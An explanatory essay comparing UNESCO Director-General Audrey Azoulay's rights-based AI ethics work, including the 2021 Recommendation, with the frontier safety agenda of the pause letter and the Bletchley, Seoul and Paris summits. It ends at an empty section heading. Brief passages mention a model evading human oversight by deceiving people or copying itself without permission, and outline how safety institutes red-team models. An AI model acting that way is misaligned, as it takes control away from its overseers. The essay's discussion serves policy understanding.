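# Audrey Azoulay's ethics-and-rights approach to AI compared with the frontier safety agenda

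## Azoulay's position and the UNESCO Recommendation, 2018 to 2022

Audrey Azoulay, a French civil servant and former culture minister, was Director-General of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science, culture, communication and information, from November 2017 to November 2025. UNESCO cannot police technology companies, but it can bring governments together to agree on common standards. It had done this for the ethics of science well before AI became a diplomatic subject, and its member states adopted declarations on the human genome in 1997 and bioethics in 2005. During Azoulay's tenure, they adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation), a non-binding text of November 2021 centred on human rights and inclusion. Another line of international AI policy took shape from 2023, at summits in Bletchley Park and Seoul and in the AI safety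 institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. It started from the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### Two ways of ranking AI risks

Present harms are harms that AI systems already in use do to people, such as when a hiring tool marks down women or a camera network tracks passers-by without their consent. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties from a weapon built with AI help. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

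A person can take all of these seriously and still have to decide which should get priority in lawmaking, funding and diplomacy. The case for putting present harms first is that there is already evidence of them, identifiable people suffer them, and lawmakers have some idea of what would help. The argument for prioritising catastrophic risk rests on scale and irreversibility. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people has an expected toll of a million deaths (probability multiplied by size), and no court could put it right afterwards. The weak point of this calculation is the probability, which for AI comes from expert judgement rather than a record of past cases, but waiting for such a record is risky because the first case might be the catastrophe.

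### Azoulay's argument

In July 2018, during her first full year in office, Azoulay used a visit to Beijing to call for a worldwide debate on AI's consequences for military affairs, security and individual freedoms, and said it "cannot happen without China", according to The Quint's *Unesco Director General seeks global debate on AI*. In an interview that summer in UNESCO's magazine, the *Courier*, she said that AI research advances very fast, while the legal, social and ethical environment that should guide it evolves slowly. Her examples were mostly of harms already visible. Algorithms trained on ordinary language had picked up its prejudices, and educational software cost too much for most of the world, so the gap between rich and poor was likely to widen.

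The United Nations (2018) published her fullest early statement in its magazine, the *UN Chronicle*, in December. In the article, she asked how to keep algorithms from infringing privacy and freedom of conscience, who is accountable when decisions are fully automated, and how to make sure that everyone, everywhere, benefits. She also asked, "Can values be programmed, and by whom?" To answer, she wrote, people must distinguish AI's immediate effects, which societies already feel, from its "long-term ramifications". She did not rank the two in the article, and she called for a common vision and a plan of action. She wanted Africa to contribute to AI's development as well as benefit from it, and a global approach to prevent a "pick-and-choose" ethics.

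UNESCO and the government of Japan held a conference on principles for AI in Paris in early March 2019. Azoulay opened it by saying that the issues AI raises "are not technological" and "concern our own humanity", as quoted in ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence urges human-centred governance of AI*. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Principles for AI* (2019), she also argued that the data behind an AI system represent choices people have made, and that scientists should not be the only ones to discuss those choices.

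The ranking came two months later, in a lecture in Paris on 7 May. There Azoulay (2019), in *(Re)Construire la confiance dans les technologies*, recalled that the physicist Stephen Hawking had predicted that AI could destroy the world. She placed the remark next to films and dystopian novels, as a sign of the fear that people's own creation will overtake them, and concluded that the right attitude is neither fear nor naivety. Then she said that before considering "strong" and self-aware AI, people must answer the essential ethical questions that current AI poses. With a little tidying, the argument runs as follows:

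1. AI systems in use or close to use raise questions that nobody has settled, such as who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes or a diagnostic system makes a mistake.
2. The wrongs at stake (inequality, abuse of power, discrimination) are human and older than the technology, which can reproduce and intensify them.
3. An AI is nothing other than the project it serves, under conditions its programmers set and with the data they supply.
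4. Therefore people must settle who decides a machine's priorities and values, and how far its autonomy should go, before they turn to strong and self-aware AI.

Azoulay used the French words *avant* (before) and *déjà* (already), so the plainest reading of "before" is chronological, meaning that questions about current systems arise sooner and need answers sooner. Someone who fears human extinction from AI could accept that, so long as work on advanced AI also starts early enough. Azoulay gave no estimate of when strong AI might arrive, which one would need to judge how early that work must start.

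The lecture gives little support, beyond its tone, for the stronger reading that present harms matter more. Azoulay did not argue that Hawking was wrong or that discrimination outweighs the destruction of the world. Reading "first" as "more tractable" has somewhat better support. Her examples have injured parties, manufacturers and existing liability law that a legislature could extend, and nothing comparable exists for a self-aware machine. But she did not make that argument herself. The safest interpretation is that "first" refers to order, with tractability as a likely reason for it.

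Dealing with current systems first could still be a mistake if strong AI arrives before that work is done. The argument therefore needs a further premise, either that strong AI is far off or that the answers worked out for current systems will also apply to it. Azoulay defended neither, though her own questions give the second some support. Her question about how much autonomy a machine should have applies as much to a future system that might escape control as to a car. "Can values be programmed?" is close to what AI safety researchers call the alignment problem, the problem of getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. By the 2019 lecture, she was asking only the political half of her question, about who decides.

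Azoulay's approach conflicts with the frontier safety agenda mainly over the claim that an AI is only the project it serves. If the claim is true, good rules for the people who commission and build AI will be enough. People who worry about loss of control reject it because they think training can produce a system whose behaviour departs from anyone's project. Azoulay was not entirely consistent on this point, since in the *Courier* interview she had spoken of machines "gaining a little more autonomy each day" whose development is hard to predict, and of deviations that nobody intends.

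### How states made the Recommendation

Azoulay's role in the Recommendation was institutional. She did not write it, so its wording is better evidence of what governments would accept than of what she believed. In November 2019 UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, instructed her as Director-General to prepare a text within two years. In March 2020 she appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions, who worked online through the first weeks of the pandemic and finished a first version by 15 May.

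UNESCO (2020) reported that the consultation that followed included experts from 155 countries and companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft. It drew more than 50,000 comments, according to the preface to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the experts' September revision.

UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) gives an unusually frank account of the negotiations between governments that followed. Delegates from 102 member states met online in April and June 2021. The April session covered only a small part of the draft, so the chair added three weeks of informal talks, in which delegates went through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs.

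Delegates disagreed several times over how much a voluntary text should demand, and the Recommendation's non-binding status seems to have helped its stronger language survive. Russia proposed adding that states would apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". The others agreed, and several remarked that this went without saying. Delegates then used the concession to defend the rest of the text. When Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to defer to domestic legislation, a large majority refused, arguing that a non-binding text already leaves national law alone. The same two countries also failed to remove a reference to the precedence of human rights.

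In UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), the experts called for continuous research on the safety risks of different routes to "long-term AI", "to avoid catastrophic harms". The adopted text keeps a call for research on safety and security risks but omits the references to long-term AI and catastrophe. The rapporteur's record has no entry on the change, so it would be a guess to say that states objected to the idea.

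The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. According to UNESCO, all 193 member states adopted it by acclamation, without a recorded vote. Azoulay presented the text to the public two days later.

### What the Recommendation contains

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) has 141 numbered paragraphs and moves from general values to practical policies. The four values are human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles, including fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight, turn these values into standards for AI. The Recommendation then lists what governments should do in eleven policy areas, including data, gender, health and labour.

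The provisions on responsibility show how the Recommendation's values, principles and policy areas connect. One of the values is that no AI system should harm or subordinate a human being or community. Under the matching principle of human oversight, states should ensure that it is always possible to attribute responsibility, at any stage of a system's life, to a person or an existing legal entity. People may hand over control in limited contexts for efficacy, but the decision to do so remains theirs. The policy area on governance advises legislators to clarify liability and not to give AI systems legal personality, the status that lets a company own property or be sued in its own name. Only Japan asked the rapporteur to note that the question of legal personality should remain open, since there was no international consensus.

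Under the Recommendation's proportionality test, anyone choosing an AI method should be able to show that it suits a legitimate aim, is proportionate to that aim, does not violate human rights, fits the context, and rests on rigorous science. Public authorities should also ask whether AI is appropriate at all, and prohibit any use that would breach the state's human rights obligations.

The Recommendation is firmer about some uses of AI. It says that "final human determination should apply" where a decision may be irreversible or may involve life and death, and that as a rule nobody should cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. It does not define the exceptions that "as a rule" allows. States also agreed that AI "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their general conduct and treating them accordingly. The experts'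 draft of September 2020 did not include the sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance or the mention of irreversible decisions, so the text became stricter on these points before adoption.

The Recommendation defines safety broadly but proposes few ways to achieve it. It describes safety risks as "unwanted harms", which could include catastrophes, and security risks as vulnerabilities to attack, and it calls for both to be prevented and eliminated throughout a system's life. The only measure named alongside this definition is better access to good training data, with privacy protection. A later paragraph calls on states and international organisations to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", which is close to the work that AI safety institutes later took up. Another calls on developers to broadly test any system identified as a potential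 risk to human rights before releasing it. Testing therefore depends on a threat to rights, whereas a safety institute would look for dangerous capabilities.

The Recommendation discusses the distant future in only one sentence, near the beginning. In the long term, AI "could challenge humans' special sense of experience and agency", with consequences for people's autonomy, worth and dignity. The French edition, UNESCO's *Recommandation sur l’éthique de l’intelligence artificielle* (2022), translates "agency" as *capacité d'agir*, the capacity to act. The concern is how people will understand themselves and how much they will still decide. The sentence touches on loss of control but does not cover systems that resist human control, and no policy action follows from it.

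### Legal force and gaps

Azoulay said in her 2019 lecture that UNESCO can adopt texts that commit its member states. The Recommendation's commitment is moral and political. It lists many things states "should" do, but no court or inspector can act against a government that ignores them. At the March 2019 conference, Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond, a senior UN official, had warned against this preference for non-binding agreements: "we cannot rely on everyone to be good." Instead of enforcement, UNESCO offers help to governments that want it, through a readiness assessment for countries and an ethical impact assessment for individual AI systems.

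The Recommendation also has no capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which extra duties begin. Where the Recommendation's obligations vary, they depend on how the AI is used. Certification should reflect the sensitivity of the field of application, and closer monitoring applies when a state buys AI for policing, welfare or the courts. This approach suits a system built for one job but not a general-purpose model, which has no single field of application and whose abilities may help an attacker as well as a student.

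For similar reasons, the Recommendation sets no specific duties for developers of the largest models. Its term "AI actor" covers anyone involved in at least one stage of a system's life, including researchers, multinational companies and end users, and their responsibility depends on their role. Companies should carry out due diligence, and states should prevent the abuse of dominant market positions. The Recommendation has no specific provisions on reporting large training runs, protecting finished models from theft or stopping development after a bad test result. This is partly because it was adopted a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

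The United States, the government best placed to impose such duties, was not a party to the text either. It was home to most of the companies then training the largest models, but it was not a UNESCO member in 2021 and followed the negotiation as an observer. Although American companies had commented on the draft in 2020, their government had no vote on the result and made no commitments, even voluntary ones. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again.

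## The pause letter, Bletchley and Seoul, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The best-known of the researchers and technology executives who signed it were Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. By September more than 30,000 people had signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

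The signatories raised near-term concerns as well as distant ones. In the same paragraph, they asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, and whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. They added that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions, a concern close to Azoulay's question about who decides a machine's values.

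UNESCO answered on 30 March by calling on governments to put the Recommendation into effect immediately. Fox News quoted Azoulay as saying that the world needs stronger ethical rules for AI and that "it is high time to implement the strategies and regulations at national level". UNESCO's boldest claim was that the Recommendation provides "all necessary safeguards". Fox News attributed those words to the agency's release, while *UN urges AI ethics recommendation enforcement after GPT-4 pause call* (2023), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, attributed nearly the same words to Azoulay herself. The claim is therefore safer to attribute to UNESCO than to her. She did not say in either account whether she supported a pause.

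### Did the Recommendation already provide the safeguards?

One way to check the claim is to set each of the letter's requests beside the closest provision in UNESCO's text.

| Request in the pause letter | Closest provision, with its paragraph number | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 57: public authorities should prohibit uses of AI that would breach human rights obligations | None |
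| Shared safety protocols for advanced AI, with independent experts auditing them | 51: testing before release where a system may threaten human rights; 53: external review; 64: measurable safety standards | Partial |
| Research to make the strongest systems safer, more interpretable and aligned | 64: research on safety risks, transparency and explainability | Partial |
| New regulators dedicated to AI | 62: oversight by appropriate authorities; 134: an ethics commission as one option | Partial |
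| Tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | 52: monitoring of all phases of a system's life | None on computing power |
| Watermarking and other ways to identify synthetic content and trace leaked models | 127: users should easily see when they are dealing with an AI | Weak |
| Auditing and certification | 43 and 56: audit, due diligence and certification | Good |
| Liability for harm that AI causes | 68: new or clearer liability rules | Good |
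| Public funding for technical safety research | 64: continuous support for research on safety and security risks | Partial |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | 118: retraining, social protection and public money for both | Good on jobs, weaker on democracy |

UNESCO had a good case on auditing, liability and jobs, because states had agreed in 2021 to much of what the signatories were now asking for. The gaps in that agreement are mostly at the training stage. Testing before release, for example, comes too late if someone steals a dangerous model before its developer releases it.

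A defender of UNESCO could say that "necessary" depends on the harm in question. UNESCO's reply named discrimination, stereotyping, disinformation and violations of privacy and other rights, and the Recommendation covers these at length, including a policy area on gender. It also covers surveillance and the needs of poorer countries, which the letter does not mention. But the letter came from people worried about losing control of advanced AI, and the claim was too strong as an answer to them. Azoulay's appeal that it was "high time" for states to act also weakens the claim, because it implies that many had not yet done so, and a voluntary text protects nobody until someone applies it. According to Fox News, just over 40 countries were then working with UNESCO on national measures.

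The letter's organisers saw the reply as helpful. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published a day later, they wrote that UNESCO had "leveraged our letter" to hurry its member states along. They denied being indifferent to present harms, such as discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers, and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive". They also explained that a pause could apply to training runs above a set amount of computation, since this is a fair proxy for a model's power.

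### What governments signed at Bletchley and Seoul

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

Much of the first half of the Bletchley Declaration resembles UNESCO's approach to AI. It notes that AI was already used in housing, employment and justice, and affirms the "necessity and urgency" of addressing human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and human oversight. It then turns to frontier AI, which it says has "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories were most concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they called a better understanding of these risks "especially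 urgent". The declaration does not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

The signatories recognised present harms as well as frontier risks, but their agenda covers only frontier AI. It consists of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing national policies that include evaluations and safety tests. On bias and rights, the signatories welcomed work already under way elsewhere, and on poorer countries they welcomed policies that "could help" with capacity-building.

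The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records "a range of views" among participants on which risks should come first, and a request that governments tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as those at the frontier. Countries also recognised UNESCO's Recommendation for having the "broadest current international applicability", which is praise for its reach more than for its suitability to frontier models. Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa. Some participants wanted to go much further on safety, by requiring developers to prove a model safe before deploying it or by having governments test models early in training. The summit left those ideas for later meetings.

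South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. It led to three texts, which the Australian government reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on a declaration and a statement on safety science, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China took part in the summit but signed none of the three texts.

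The ministers were more specific than the Bletchley signatories had been. Their two examples of a severe risk were a model that gives meaningful help to a non-state group seeking chemical or biological weapons and a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe and have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The Recommendation has no capability thresholds of this kind, though at Seoul they were still only planned.

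Inclusion became one of the Seoul summit's three official goals, alongside safety and innovation. The ministers promised AI education, joint research with developing countries and attention to linguistic diversity in safety testing. The Bletchley signatories had listed "bias mitigation", but the words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear in any of the Seoul texts. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the summit that companies and governments were still deploying AI with little oversight, and asked for human rights, dignity and agency to be "front and center", as China Daily reported.

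### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The law firm Freshfields summarised what each company agreed to do:

1. Publish a safety framework that explains how it will measure the risks of its frontier models.
2. State the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and the steps it will take to stay below them.
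3. Refrain from developing or deploying a model if no safeguard can keep the risk below those thresholds.

The third promise is a conditional version of the pause. The letter's signatories wanted everyone to stop at once, whereas a company under the Seoul commitments stops when its own framework requires it to. The company also chooses the threshold and judges whether its safeguards are good enough, so commercial pressure could easily make its judgments too optimistic. Bengio, a leading voice for frontier safety, welcomed the commitments but said in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". UNESCO, the main institution of the ethics agenda, had made much the same point about industry self-regulation in its reply to the pause letter.

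### How a safety institute tests a model

Testing by someone other than the developer is a partial remedy. Britain launched the first AI safety institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, where companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers acknowledged that some risks "already manifest as harms to people today" and that others were more contentious. They also called AI a human creation that people have the power to shape, which resembles Azoulay's 2019 claim that an AI is only the project it serves. But the institute works on the assumption that developers may not know everything their product can do.

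A capability evaluation at the institute combines several methods, roughly in this order:

1. Staff choose a danger to investigate. The trade association techUK (2024) listed four areas: misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems, and the strength of a model's safeguards. A company may give access before release, or the institute may test a model that is already public.
2. Automated tests put hundreds of questions to the model. The AI Safety Institute describes these as broad but shallow. They give a baseline and show where to look more closely.
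3. Specialists then spend time with the model, trying to draw out dangerous abilities and to break its safeguards. This is called red-teaming.
4. In agent evaluations, testers give the model tools, such as access to a database, and see how far it can get with a task semi-autonomously.
5. In human uplift studies, researchers measure how much the model helps a person with a harmful task compared with existing tools such as internet search.

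The comparison in the last step matters because much dangerous information is already public. Suppose 10 out of 100 novices using a search engine complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task, and 30 out of 100 using the model do, so the uplift is 20 percentage points. If 30 had also completed it with the search engine, the uplift would have been zero, however alarming the model's answers looked.

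No single test is conclusive, and the institute, known as AISI, called the field "still very much an open science" after evaluating 16 models in its first year. A poor score may mean that the testers failed to bring out an ability the model has. A high score shows what a model can do, but not how likely anyone is to use it that way. In 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish.

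These methods would not reveal whether a welfare office that uses the same model treats applicants fairly, so a model could pass every test for weapons and hacking and still be the wrong choice for deciding on benefits. To judge fairness, someone has to examine the office's data, its procedures and the people affected, which is closer to UNESCO's ethical impact assessment. The institute does some work on everyday effects, including a 2026 study of how a question's phrasing affects a model's tendency to flatter the user.

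### Who took part

More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions signed an open letter calling Bletchley "a missed opportunity" because it shut out workers and others directly affected by AI (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*).

The official list of organisations in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) supports part of the complaint, since it includes no trade unions. Twenty of the 40 industry bodies that attended had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). But the ethics camp was also there in small numbers. The list includes the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, two of the best-known groups working on present harms, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights.

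UNESCO also attended the Bletchley summit, as one of seven multilateral organisations, but did not sign the declaration. The participant list names no individuals, so it does not show whether Azoulay attended. UNESCO was not listed at Seoul, where the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) names only the European Commission, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the United Nations as multilateral participants. The Seoul list was shorter overall, with nine academic and civil society bodies compared with 46 at Bletchley, so UNESCO's absence was not necessarily a snub.

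Few poorer countries were represented at either meeting. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African governments at Bletchley. Only Rwanda is on the Seoul list, although ministers from all three signed the Seoul statement. By contrast, 193 states had a vote on the Recommendation.

The organisers had two answers. Matt Clifford, who helped plan Bletchley, said that the venue was small and the hosts wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). This is the more persuasive answer, since 28 governments can agree on a technical programme faster than 193, but it doesn't explain how the hosts chose whom to invite. The UK government wrote in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that it would invite a small number of participants "who have already done thinking in this area", a test that favours countries which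 already have AI experts. The second answer, which the government gave to the UK Parliament, was that the signatories represented a majority of the world's population and economy. That is true, but mostly because they included China and India, and a majority of this kind does little to represent a country such as Senegal or Bolivia.

### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

The most serious charge against the frontier agenda is that it draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

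*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies directly to *Nature*'s editorial and asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the links between them. Its title suggests the underlying principle that the larger a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. This principle counters the view that existential risk deserves no attention, but it does not answer the charge of distraction, because a person can agree that both kinds of risk deserve attention and still find that one crowds out the other in practice.

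*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the causal steps behind the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Critics say, for example, that such talk feeds hype and investment in AI. For this to count as distraction, the talk must have caused the hype, and the hype must then have kept people from dealing with present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the first step, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made people worry more about existential risk. It concedes that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but it is doubtful that existential risk gave them their influence. The Seoul summit gives the critics some support on this point, because governments sought out the companies as builders of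 frontier models and obtained voluntary promises from them.

In survey experiments published in 2025, Hoes and Gilardi exposed participants to narratives about existential risk from AI. The participants became more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about current harms. This counts against the simplest form of the distraction charge, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry and directs it at whichever danger sounds worst.

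The finding is much weaker evidence about governments and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that it leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, money, expertise and regulatory attention. A survey participant can be concerned about two things at once, but institutions have limited time and money. A summit lasts two days, and a ministry that hires a biosecurity specialist cannot spend the same salary on someone to audit welfare algorithms. To test the charge against institutions, researchers would need to compare budgets, staff and legislative time before and after 2023, and estimate what would have happened without the summits.

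The events of these two years offer evidence for both sides. The Bletchley work programme focused exclusively on frontier AI, as the critics would predict. Their opponents could point to the week of the pause letter, when an appeal about runaway AI gave UNESCO an occasion to press governments on discrimination and privacy. CGTN reported that on the day of UNESCO's reply, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new commercial releases of GPT-4, which it called "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety". The group's president, Marc Rotenberg, had also signed the pause letter.

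## The Paris summit and UNESCO's work with governments, 2025

France and India co-chaired the next summit in the series, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Much of the programme covered jobs, culture, energy and AI in the public interest. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, which brought the series closer, at least in attendance, to what Azoulay had called for four months earlier. In *Discours d’Audrey Azoulay, Directrice générale de l’UNESCO*, Azoulay (2024) had told UNESCO's Executive Board that a common future with AI was possible only if every region of the world had a say in it.

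### What the Paris Statement contains

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the summit's closing text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full. The signatories cited the Recommendation among the initiatives they were building on. UNESCO had attended Bletchley without signing anything, but it was among the international organisations that signed in Paris.

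| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Paris Statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | "Necessity and urgency" of addressing human rights, fairness, bias and privacy | AI should be "human rights based"; gender equality and linguistic diversity appear, but not bias, discrimination or privacy |
| Inclusion | A general promise to work together inclusively | Wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides, is the first of six priorities |
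| Capacity-building | Welcomes policies that "could help" poorer countries | "Need and urgency" of assisting developing countries, with a new platform for public interest AI |
| Severe risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially through cyberattacks and biotechnology | No mention; praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits' work on safety |
| Planned work | Shared research on frontier risks, evaluations and safety tests | Support for public interest projects, and observatories for AI's effects on jobs and energy use |

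At Bletchley, governments had called a better understanding of frontier risks "especially urgent". In Paris they described inequality between countries as urgent, and some committed money to addressing it. France announced $400 million for Current AI, a foundation that supports public datasets and open-source tools and is backed by nine governments, including those of Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria.

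The Paris text, though, covers rights in less detail than the Bletchley one. Its signatories affirmed human rights in general terms but left out specific harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, that take up much of the Recommendation. Azoulay's agenda had always combined protecting people from AI with giving more people access to it, and the Paris summit did much more for access than for protection.

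The Statement gave severe risks even less attention. The signatories specifically promised to keep addressing only one danger, the risk to "information integrity", which roughly means disinformation. Ministers at Seoul had planned to bring proposals for risk thresholds to the French summit, but the Statement contains none.

### Who signed, and who refused

China and India signed, as did seven African countries, compared with the three that had attended Bletchley. But the list is less global than it looks, since 27 of the 58 signatories were European Union member states.

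Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit declaration, apparently for different reasons. The British government said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions of national security. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, quotes this explanation in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. The British objection is similar to the frontier safety camp's complaint.

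The American reasons are less certain. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports wide speculation that the Trump administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. He also cites a report in *The Times* that American officials wanted no reference to existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. If that is right, the final text met only the first of these demands. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and criticized countries that wanted burdensome regulation. His government therefore had little reason to sign a text from either camp.

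### UNESCO's session at the summit

UNESCO organised a ministerial session alongside the summit, titled "Preparing AI for the World, Preparing the World for AI". Ministers from eleven countries, six of them African, compared how they were adapting policies and training people, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Participates in UNESCO Discussions on AI Readiness* (2025). The Philippine science secretary, Renato Solidum, described programmes that had trained more than 49,000 people in data science and AI. Five of the countries, including Peru and the Philippines, are not listed as signatories to the Paris Statement, so UNESCO was reaching some governments that the main summit text did not.

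Azoulay does not seem to have any published remarks from the summit. Her closest statement in time is a message for the International Day of Education on 24 January, which UNESCO had devoted to AI that year. In *Mensaje de la Sra. Audrey Azoulay, Directora General de la UNESCO*, Azoulay (2025) described AI as the seed of an anthropological revolution, because it unsettles people's relations with machines and their idea of their own intelligence. This idea is similar to the Recommendation's one sentence about the distant future.

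Azoulay then turned to classrooms. Fewer than 10% of the schools and universities UNESCO surveyed in 2023 had rules on generative AI, and in 2022 only seven countries had AI frameworks or programmes for teachers. UNESCO's guidance suggested a minimum age of 13 for using AI in class. She also warned that AI could distort the history of the Holocaust and feed antisemitism unless safeguards came quickly. As in 2019, she moved from a broad question about humanity to problems that ministries could start work on immediately.

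### The safety camp's complaint

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, raised similar concerns. Civil society groups had also called the Bletchley summit a "missed opportunity", but for almost the opposite reason.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for RUSI gives the most detailed version of the complaint. He wrote that the organisers had "excised" risk rather than just given it a lower priority. Researchers and companies presented work on security threats and safety frameworks at hurriedly organised events in hotels around Paris. Inside the summit, discussion of the first International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. Governments had commissioned this scientific review after Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio had chaired it. Delegates heard from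 the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet also pointed out that the companies that made safety commitments at Seoul had promised to publish their frameworks in time for Paris, but the French programme had no session to follow this up. The commitments were voluntary and each company judged its own compliance, so a public meeting of governments was one of the few occasions when anyone could have asked an executive to explain a weak framework. The missing session probably did more damage than the banners about "science fiction", which were only rhetoric.

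All three critics belong to the frontier safety community, whose subject lost its place at the summit, so their disappointment is unsurprising. But Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that discussion of current harms was "notably muted", an observation that did not help his side. It is consistent with the Statement, which does not mention bias or privacy, and it counts against the idea that the summit simply replaced one camp's risks with the other's. Much of the time spent on catastrophic risk at Bletchley went to economic growth in Paris, where France announced €109 billion of private investment in AI and the European Commission announced a €200 billion investment programme.

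### The case for a broader agenda

Alondra Nelson, an American sociologist, had led work on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In *Three Fallacies*, her speech at President Macron's dinner for leaders at the Élysée Palace on 10 February, Nelson (2025) said that the purpose of AI is people, not efficiency or scale, and that its public benefits will not arrive by themselves. She also rejected the belief that societies must trade safety against progress, or rights against innovation. As examples, she said that environmental standards had driven the development of catalytic converters, regulation had made aircraft safer, and research on aligning AI with human values had improved the technology.

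Vance was at the dinner. In his speech the next day, he said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Nelson's examples answer people who, like Vance, think that rules kill innovation. They are less help in deciding which of two kinds of risk should get more time at a two-day summit. The catalytic converter shows that regulation can be worthwhile, but not which regulation to discuss first.

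The better defence of the broad agenda is that it draws in more governments. A government with no frontier AI company and few AI researchers has little to gain from a meeting about testing frontier models, and it may well stay away or not be invited. António Guterres addressed this concern in Paris when he urged leaders not to let AI create a world of "haves and have-nots" (Guterres, 2025, *Secretary-General, at Action Summit, urges working together so AI expedites sustainable development*). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for access for all, especially in poorer countries. If safety rules ever need worldwide support, for example to stop a developer from moving somewhere more lenient, it will help if these governments are already taking part.

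Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the wider issues matter but wanted them discussed elsewhere. He thought a summit covering acceleration, extreme risk and inclusion would produce watered-down results on all three. A narrow process on frontier security might also be easier for Washington to accept, since it would not require society-wide regulation. Campos and Touzet mentioned a softer option of splitting future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for AI in the public interest. The drawback of either plan is that countries outside the frontier talks would have little influence over how the others handle a danger that could affect everyone.

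### The institutes change their names

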